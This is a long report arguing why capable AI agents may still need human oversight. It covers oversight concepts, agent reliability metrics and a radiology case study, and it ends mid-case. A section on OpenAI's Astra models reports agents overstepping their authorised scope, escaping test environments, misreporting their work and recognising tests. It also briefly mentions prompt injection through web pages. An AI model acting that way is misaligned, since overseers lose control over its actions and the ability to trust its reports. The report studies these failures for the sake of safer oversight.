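# Why capable autonomous AI systems may still need human oversight

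## What full autonomy and human oversight mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is supervision by people who are prepared, informed and empowered to intervene in ways that reduce the risk of harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject back to decades of research on how people supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power, factories and weapons. Oversight has become more important with AI systems that act over many steps without an instruction for each one. Such a system may be able to do a whole task by itself, which raises the question of what role a person would still have.

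One answer is that before people leave a task to a capable machine, they also need to know how often it fails in real use, and somebody has to answer for any harm. The law may also reserve for a person the power to stop the system or make the decision. On this view, people cannot leave some tasks to a machine alone even if it can do them. The strength of the argument depends a good deal on what "alone" and "oversight" mean, and the literature uses both words loosely.

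### Agents, capability and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, not only by producing text. Tools are the programs through which the model acts, such as a web browser. For example, a system that looks up an address, writes an email, sends it and books a meeting room is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts the email is not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The paper narrows this to software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment.

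Autonomy is different from capability, which is what a system can do at its best or on average in tests. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they insist that this is a choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

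"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes five ways to run an agent with the same model, tools, computer and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent's abilities stay the same, but the user's role changes. An *operator* plans the work and gets the agent's help on demand. A *collaborator* shares the planning and execution with the agent. A *consultant* comments on a plan that the agent draws up and carries out. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential step. An *observer* can read the logs but can intervene only by using an emergency off-switch.

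Other writers measure autonomy differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, lists some scales based on the agent's task performance and others based on the agent's or the user's role. Performance-based scales have a drawback for this report because they make autonomy rise with ability by definition, which leaves no room to ask whether a capable system should act alone.

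End-to-end autonomy means that a system carries a task from input to final effect without needing a person to do any step. A system still has this autonomy when a person watches it and can stop it, because it would finish the task without that person. Full autonomy and human supervision are therefore compatible, which people often overlook in public arguments about "removing the human".

### Gates and switches

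Engineers usually describe the division of work between people and machines as a scale. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. This definition doesn't specify which functions are automated, or how much of each. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of function, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set each of them anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so a machine may gather and analyse data without help and leave the choice to a person. The paper proposes judging a level of automation mainly by its effect on the human operator's performance, and then by criteria that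 include the automation's reliability and the severity of the consequences, so a machine's ability to perform a function does not by itself settle whether to automate it.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, summarises a coarser scale that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. Its five levels are no automation, a system that only makes suggestions, one that acts once the human agrees, one that acts unless the human vetoes it, and one that leaves the human nothing to do.

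In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that such scales overlook a break between adjacent levels. On the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues use, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while a computer at level 6 allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. If the person does nothing, the action goes through at level 6 but not at level 5.

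From this test come the two central definitions:

- **Human-in-the-loop** is an arrangement in which no decision takes effect without a person's contribution. In the formal version, a person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if, without that person's contribution, no run of the process can effectively produce a decision. The person is a *gate*.
- **Human-on-the-loop** is an arrangement in which the system acts by default and a person can stop, change or reverse what it does. Formally, every default run (every run in which nobody outside the process intervenes) produces a decision, and there is some possible run in which the person prevents, modifies or overrides it. The person is a *switch*.

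Suppose a bank employee has to approve every loan refusal that a system proposes, and in three years she has approved them all. Under the causal test she is in the loop, even though the process can look fully automated, because no refusal goes out without her approval. The word "effectively" in the definition covers her case, since a refusal that cannot yet take effect does not count as an output. Her record of approving every refusal does not change her place in the causal chain, though it matters a great deal in judging whether her presence is worth anything.

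If an agent announces a bank transfer and makes it ten seconds later unless someone cancels, the person who can cancel is on the loop. She would still be on the loop if the veto window were ten hours. An approval form that treats silence as consent after a deadline also only lets a person stop the action, even if the company's documents describe it as human approval. Ten seconds may be ample for someone watching a single valve and useless for someone with forty transfers on the screen, but that difference affects how well they can supervise, not whether they are on the loop.

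In-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight are easy to confuse because they look alike when someone intervenes. Baum and Laux note that an in-the-loop person is causally necessary for every outcome, while an on-the-loop supervisor becomes causally necessary only for the outcomes where she steps in. They also consider a supervisor who watches carefully and lets a decision pass. She makes no causal difference to that decision, but she would have stopped it if it had been bad, and much of the value of supervision lies in this readiness to intervene.

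Researchers use the terms for human oversight inconsistently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human-on-the-loop" for the supervision of low-risk systems, which classifies arrangements by danger rather than by causal role. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three origins of "human in the loop". In aviation it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning someone whose input helps to train the model. The causal test is practical because an outsider can apply it without resolving these differences, by finding out what the system does when nobody responds.

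### During the action, after it and beforehand

Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of on-the-loop control by when a person acts. In the *synchronous* mode, a person watches operations and can intervene before a decision takes effect. In the *asynchronous* mode, a person reviews what has happened and changes how the system behaves from then on. In the *anticipatory* mode, a person sets limits beforehand, such as what the system may do and within what bounds, and revises them with experience.

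A weekly audit of logs is asynchronous. A team that reads an agent's logs every Friday can adjust the agent's settings or order retraining, but the decisions it reviews have already taken effect. Whether that is good enough depends mostly on what the team can still undo. On Friday it can correct a badly worded product description, but it can't restore a customer's only copy of a file the agent deleted on Monday.

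Suppose instead that the firm holds the week's outputs until the review. Baum and Laux class this as synchronous control with latency, because a person can intervene before the outputs take effect, regardless of how much time passes. They do not spell out that the reviewers' role depends on what happens if nobody acts. The reviewers are a switch if the batch goes out on Friday evening unless somebody objects, but by Baum and Laux's own definition they are a gate if it goes out only once they release it.

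If a car brakes faster than anyone could intervene, synchronous control is impossible. A person who can adjust the brake's sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a range set by law, still has anticipatory control. To avoid counting every design decision as human control, Baum and Laux set three conditions. The person must set the limits for a process that is in service, set them for a particular context of use, and be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A threshold that an engineer fixes once and nobody can revise is therefore ordinary design. By that standard, a driver who cannot change the settings of her emergency brake is not on the loop for braking. The car makes that decision autonomously, and requiring it to ask her first would defeat the purpose of the brake.

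Researchers disagree about which mode of oversight suits AI agents. Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to watch or review, while limits set in advance stay workable, though they present this as a line of work still to be developed. Mitchell and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that agents are so flexible that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, so someone has to assess its conduct while it runs. A spending cap shows why both have a point. It holds however the agent makes a purchase, so no one has to foresee the route. But it limits only spending, so it wouldn't stop an agent from publishing a private file.

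### One system, several decisions

Baum and Laux describe an automated car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route around traffic unless she overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. She has anticipatory control over emergency braking if she can adjust its settings, and otherwise has no control over it. We can therefore say whether the car is autonomous only with respect to a particular decision.

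The same holds for agents. When Feng and colleagues describe the user as an approver, she specifies in advance which actions require her consent, such as anything that involves a login screen, and the agent does the rest without asking. Such mixed arrangements are hard to fit into the formal definitions. Suppose an agent buys office supplies and needs approval only for orders above 500 euros. If purchasing is treated as one process, the person is neither in the loop, since small orders go through without her, nor on the loop, since large orders do not go through by default. The definitions are easier to apply if large and small orders are treated as separate processes. Large orders wait for her approval, while small ones go through by default, and she may or may not be able to stop them.

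Whoever defines where a process starts and ends decides how much human oversight it appears to have. For example, a company could truthfully say that its hiring has a human in the loop because a manager signs every contract, even if software rejects nine in ten applicants before a manager sees their names.

### Presence is not yet oversight

The definitions so far describe a person's place in the process, but not whether the person does any good there. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI system creates. The bank employee who has approved every output may meet none of these conditions. If she approves outputs without judging them, she is rubber-stamping, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which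 applies the taxonomy, concludes that this kind of approval step provides no oversight.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

- *Causal power*: she can actually change what the system does or what follows from it. A mere observer cannot, and neither can someone with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores her objections as a matter of course.
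- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on that action and follow through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the job. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, the condition fails, and the fault lies with the job.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

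The ten-second veto shows that a supervisor can meet one condition and fail another. The cancel button works, so she has causal power. But if checking a transfer takes a minute, she lacks epistemic access and can only cancel blindly or let everything through. This problem is common with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face one permission prompt after another until "approval fatigue" sets in and they stop paying attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output or its lack of warnings, has a similar effect. Gaube and colleagues regard the worst outcome as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

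Several people can share oversight of one system. Gaube and colleagues separate the *task layer*, where the work gets done, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. In their example, an AI tool flags suspected bleeding on head scans. The emergency clinician who uses the flags to treat a patient belongs to the task layer, while a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the tool's performance drifts over time belong to the oversight layer. The oversight layer often has to combine real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of the whole by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That makes "this system is under human oversight" an empirical claim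 that can turn out false. The claim is hard to check because, as Baum and Laux admit, there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

Baum and Laux also claim, which is open to doubt, that oversight is always a form of on-the-loop control, so an approver, as approver, is never an overseer. Yet an approver who studies each proposal and refuses the bad ones seems to fit their own definition, since she is prepared, she monitors, and she intervenes by refusing. They reply that she holds two roles at once, and that someone whose job is to keep a process moving is badly placed to doubt it. Mitchell and colleagues treat human-in-the-loop as a common approach to oversight. Both papers accept that a compulsory click doesn't prove that anyone exercised judgement, which matters more than the label. The label does, however, affect how one reads the law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation,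 on solely automated decisions, reads most naturally as requiring a gate, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a formal gate.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the case for keeping people runs as follows.

1. Leaving a consequential task to a machine requires evidence of reliability, that is, of how consistently the system does the task acceptably under the conditions of real use. Capability scores do not supply that evidence.
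2. Some laws require that a person can stop the system, or that a person takes the decision.
3. When a system does harm, someone must answer for it and pay.
4. A person in the process or over it helps to meet these demands.
5. So there are tasks that people cannot leave to a machine alone, although the machine is able to do them.

Step 4 is the weak step in the argument, because showing that a person helps does not show that a person is necessary. A company might gather its evidence in long trials, cover its losses with insurance, and then run the system with no person involved. The conclusion follows only if nothing else available meets the task's demand as well as a person does. Where a statute requires a person, this is true by the statute's wording. Where the demand is for reliability or accountability, it has to be shown for each task, and sometimes it can't be. Feng and colleagues acknowledge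 that a user may make the result worse, for example when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

Step 3 also demands both that someone pay for harm and that someone answer for it morally, and people often confuse the two. An insurer can pay for harm that no individual could have prevented, but answering for it morally takes more. Sterz and colleagues observe that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Conversely, a company does not make someone morally responsible just by naming them as a system's overseer. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people who oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than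 participants who had one. These reports of how people felt do not settle who was to blame, but they fit the worry about a "moral crumple zone", which *AI and Human Oversight* relays from the medical literature, where clinicians and even patients become scapegoats for an opaque system's failures. The need for someone to answer for harm is therefore a reason for real oversight, not token oversight.

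### Three readings of "cannot"

The word "cannot" in the conclusion is ambiguous. On the *practical* reading, it means that letting the machine act alone would be unwise, given what people know about its failures and their consequences. This restriction can stop applying. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one interviewee discussing the energy industry wanted humans in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Other interviewees also expected humans to move from in the loop to on the loop.

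On the *legal* reading, "cannot" means that the law forbids the machine to act alone or allows it only under certain conditions. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* also describes a defence project in a country whose law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The study treats this requirement as a bar to on-the-loop deployment, whatever the technology can do. Better sensors would not remove that bar, but an act of parliament could. Legal limits like this one apply only in a particular place and time, and their existence is weak evidence that they are wise.

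On the *moral* reading, leaving the decision to a machine would be wrong even if the machine were reliable and the law allowed it. For instance, someone might hold that a defendant who faces prison is owed a judgement by another human being. Neither a lower error rate nor a change in the law would refute that claim, and anyone who makes it has to defend it on moral grounds.

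## Why being able to do a task is not the same as being trusted to do it alone

The case for human oversight starts from the claim that leaving a consequential task to a machine requires evidence that it is reliable. An airline's AI agent may be able to read a refund request, check the fare rules and issue the right refund. To be reliable, it has to keep doing so with the requests customers actually send, including badly worded ones and ones that arrive while the booking database is down. Even if the agent would get 9,999 requests in 10,000 right, an airline that has watched it handle only fifty has no good grounds for believing that.

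An AI system needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its output before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers review the suggestions. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a good assistant when someone reviews its work, but still be too unreliable to work alone.

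### Small errors over long tasks

An agent's work usually consists of many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the task requires all *n* steps to succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time at 99% per step, and about 95% of the time at 99.9%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.98% of its steps right, or make one error in roughly 5,000.

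Real agents don't fail independently from step to step, so the average failure rate per step doesn't determine how often an agent completes a long task. If steps fail 1% of the time on average, the success rate for 50-step tasks can be anywhere from 50%, if no task contains more than one failure, to 99%, if all the failures occur in 1% of tasks, where every step fails.

Failures seem to cluster by task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, runs each test task six times. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could tell these groups apart in advance could delegate the first third and do the others themselves,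 but the average success rate doesn't identify which tasks are in which group.

The simple formula also ignores that agents can often notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 60%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that sets out METR's method, attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

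An agent can recover from a mistake only if the mistake becomes visible and the agent can undo the step. It can rerun a program that crashed, but it can't unsend an email or reliably get back money it has paid to a stranger. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. METR's results may therefore overstate how well agents would do at work where a single mistake decides the outcome.

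### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends heavily on the success rate required. METR estimates how long each task in its suite takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Time horizons therefore measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

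On METR's original suite of tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who needs the model to succeed four times in five would therefore have to limit it to tasks of under half an hour, even though it succeeds about half the time on tasks nearly five hours long.

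METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January 2026. The most recent model on its chart is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at four hours. When METR added the model, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 16-hour figure is therefore best read as a sign that the model has reached the limit of what the suite can measure.

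Even below that edge, the uncertainty is large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its 50% horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It noted that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models solved more of the task suite.

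Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. The 80% figures partly address his objection, but 80% still means one failure in five, and no bank would let such a system handle its payments alone. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, explaining that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

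### Running the same task again

An average over many tasks can't show whether an agent would do the same thing twice, so Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times with each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance with web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

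One measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. For example, if an airline agent receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times, the task scores 0.04. Such an agent is a problem for the airline even if its average success rate looks acceptable, because two customers in identical circumstances can get opposite answers.

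Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than a combined reliability score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

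Recent models were better *calibrated*, meaning their stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely. But on GAIA, they had not become noticeably better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to those they got wrong. That ability matters a great deal for oversight because it lets an agent handle the clear cases alone and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

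The flat trend in consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score on it. If a better model succeeds half the time, the score falls to 0, even though that model is more useful. Improving capability can therefore hold the score down for a while. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with a single agent program for each. On the other hand, Rabanser and colleagues switched off a deliberate source of randomness where the model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these.

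*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a stricter measure that doesn't reward constant failure: how often *all* repeated trials succeed without side effects. If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, at least one of five attempts will almost certainly succeed, but all five will succeed only 59% of the time. A developer showing what a model can do may reasonably report the best of five, but a customer who depends on it every day needs all five to succeed.

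### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose an agent handles *n* test cases without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. So 300 clean cases support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

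Showing that an agent rarely fails takes far more tests than most people expect. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake, so a clean pilot of that size is weak evidence that the failure rate is any lower. Five clean runs of one task, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, support only the claim that the failure rate on that task is below about 45%. They also cite the US aviation regulator's much stricter target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing directly for that standard would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers in such fields therefore also analyze the design, and they combine that analysis with test results in a safety case.

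The rule holds only if the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. Three hundred refund requests generated from one template may amount to a handful of independent trials. The tester can also bias the result by deciding afterwards what counts as good enough, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. It also keeps the measures separate, so that a good score for task success can't offset a bad one for breaking rules.

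Evidence that an agent is reliable becomes weaker when conditions change, because the old cases no longer represent the new ones. *Defining AI Agents* notes that developers often test agents in conditions that differ from real use. Medical AI tools can lose accuracy when they are moved from one hospital to another. Even a trivial change can cause errors. Rabanser and colleagues describe a flight database that, after an update, returns its fields in a new order and writes dates differently. A person would hardly notice, but an agent that relied on the old layout might read the wrong departure time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

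Replacing the model has a similar effect, and strictly speaking it resets the count of clean cases to zero. Old results are still some evidence if the new model closely resembles the old one, but nobody can say how much without testing the new model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act is tacitly based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that this assumption is harder to sustain for agents.

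Attackers pose a different problem because they search for inputs that make a system fail. For instance, an outsider may plant an instruction in a web page that the agent will read. An agent could pass 30,000 ordinary cases and still fail every time against one well-chosen trick. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of their tests.

### One defect, many people

Failure rates also don't measure whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose an office decides 10,000 benefit applications a month. If its clerks make mistakes on 1% of them, independently of one another, about 100 applicants get a wrong decision each month, and the number will rarely fall below 70 or rise above 130. Now suppose software decides every case correctly in 99 months out of 100, but in the remaining month a faulty update makes it misread dates of birth, and it wrongly refuses all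 10,000 applicants. Its long-run error rate would also be 1%, but all the harm would occur in one month, and the appeals office could not cope with it.

Clerks and software differ only in degree here, because clerks share training and forms, and a misleading instruction can lead many of them into the same mistake. Software is easier to correct once somebody finds the defect, because one repair fixes every copy. The damage depends mostly on how many decisions take effect before anyone notices the problem.

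Faulty updates are hard to rule out by testing. If a system makes 10,000 correct decisions in a month, they count as only one trial of whether updates are faulty, because they all came from the same version of the software. To show by testing alone that fewer than one update in a hundred is faulty, an office would need about 300 updates in a row without a fault.

Failures also differ in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a common pattern in which most of an agent's failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their combined score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would look good on average.

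### Staying within authorised scope

An agent can complete a task correctly and still do something it had no permission to do. In another example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent changes an airline booking as the caller asks but skips the required identity check. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, and a test that looks only at the final booking would record a success, even though the agent would have done the same for an impostor. Testing whether an agent stays within its authority therefore requires checking its steps as well as the outcome.

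A more capable model doesn't necessarily behave better. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and worse at staying within the limits that users set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, and that it did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

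The two changes may have been connected. The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said that it was hard to balance persistence against restraint. An agent that looks for a way around every obstacle will finish more tasks, but it will also break more rules, because some obstacles were put there to stop it. For example, a folder may be locked because of a technical fault or because its owner chose to lock it.

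These accounts come from the company through the press and give no rates, so outsiders can't judge how often the model overstepped. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, left its permitted scope more often than older OpenAI models did in simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, sometimes after reasoning that the action was out of bounds. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation may have affected its behaviour. In other incidents in 2026, though, agents got out of their test environments and reached real outside systems.

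The GPT-6.1 case also shows the value of testing, since OpenAI found the regression before release and held the model back. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's safety test report, or system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as people intend), but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a long series of clean test results may not reflect how it behaves in real use.

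### If error rates keep falling

One objection is that error rates are falling fast, and that tests experts called hard have been solved within about a year. METR's figures support this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do software tasks of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours less than three years later, as Lee recounts. METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026, and by May it warned that the best model had exceeded the suite's range. Performance is also improving at the stricter standard of 80% success. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about three hours in August 2025, and by the following spring Claude Mythos Preview could handle four-hour tasks at 80%. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. On this view, reliability lags behind capability by some months, and people only have to wait.

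Progress may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of real research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

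In the same data, agents succeeded alone in 79% of cases when they monitored a model's training, but in 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI also cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

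Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, far below what extrapolations from METR's tests suggest. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. A gap is plausible, though, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and real work often lacks both. But agents could still be improving rapidly despite the gap, so Naam's figures don't refute the objection.

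Rabanser and colleagues reply to the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable. They accept this for a model that is always right, but answer that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks. Until models reach it, one model may fail on a known group of tasks while another with the same accuracy fails unpredictably on any of them. This seems right for open-ended work. On a narrow task, such as sorting invoices by date, an agent may make so few errors that their pattern no longer matters, and reviewing every result may cost more than the errors would.

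Better models therefore weaken the premise. They get more steps right and repair more of their own errors, so a 50-step task that earlier models might have failed becomes routine. The most recent models that Rabanser and colleagues tested also broke the rules of the airline test markedly less often than older ones. If this continues, there will be fewer tasks for which unreliability is a good reason to keep human oversight.

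As models improve, people still need evidence that they are reliable, and showing a lower failure rate takes more of it. Showing that a model fails only once in 10,000 cases takes a hundred times as many clean cases as showing that it fails only once in 100. A firm that handles 100 cases a day would need 300 days to collect 30,000, and by then it might have changed models several times. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. A large firm could collect 30,000 cases in an hour, but it would learn little from them about how the agent copes when conditions change. People also give better models longer tasks and run more copies of them, so a shared defect can affect more people before anyone finds it.

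Someone or something has to decide whether each test case came out right, though this does not mean a person must approve every action forever. If a program must produce a known result, software can check it thousands of times a night, so this argument gives little reason to keep a person at that step. Checking a treatment plan or a legal brief requires judgement. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge safety violations, and they list as a limitation of their study that such a judge can be unreliable too. For such tasks, people have to assess at least a sample of the results before anyone can know the failure rate.

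## Three cases in which capable systems still needed people: radiology, software and a shop

An AI system may do the central task of a job well and still not replace the people who do that job, for reasons that differ from case to case. Its performance may drop when it moves from tests to real use. The law may require a person. Replacing people may save too little money, or expose a firm to losses it can't insure against. Much of the job may be work that no benchmark covers. Better models directly remove only the first of these obstacles, so it helps to ask which obstacles would remain if a system did its tested task perfectly.

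That question also separates oversight from other work. An AI-run shop needs someone to fill the shelves, but that person isn't supervising the agent that runs the shop. If people still work alongside a machine, that is therefore weak evidence that it needs supervision.

### Radiology after CheXNet

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". A year later, a model called CheXNet reportedly detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. It was trained on more than 100,000 images and could classify a new one in under a second on a single consumer graphics card.

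In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an essay from September 2025, Mousa asks why the profession was thriving despite AI. By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology. Yet American residency programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and the profession's vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015.

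Part of the explanation is that none of the 700 models can read every kind of scan. Most answer a single question about a single type of image, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules. About 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together make up only a minority of the imaging that American hospitals do. A radiologist who wanted to use AI for even a modest part of a day's work would have to switch between dozens of models and know which question each one answers.

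The models also do worse outside the hospitals where their developers trained them. Mousa reports that performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points, so a tool that is right about 95 scans in 100 at its home hospital might be right about only 75 elsewhere. Sometimes the developers have fitted the model too closely to its training data. In other cases the new hospital uses slightly different scanners or records its data differently, which is harder to fix. Developers often don't find out before release, because 38% of the models that reported their number of test sites in 2024 had been tested at only one hospital.

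Training data make the problem worse. Developers tend to keep images that several experts agree on and discard those that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle, so models learn mostly from cases doctors already find easy. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image. A person who knows the patient has just had an operation would be unlikely to make that mistake.

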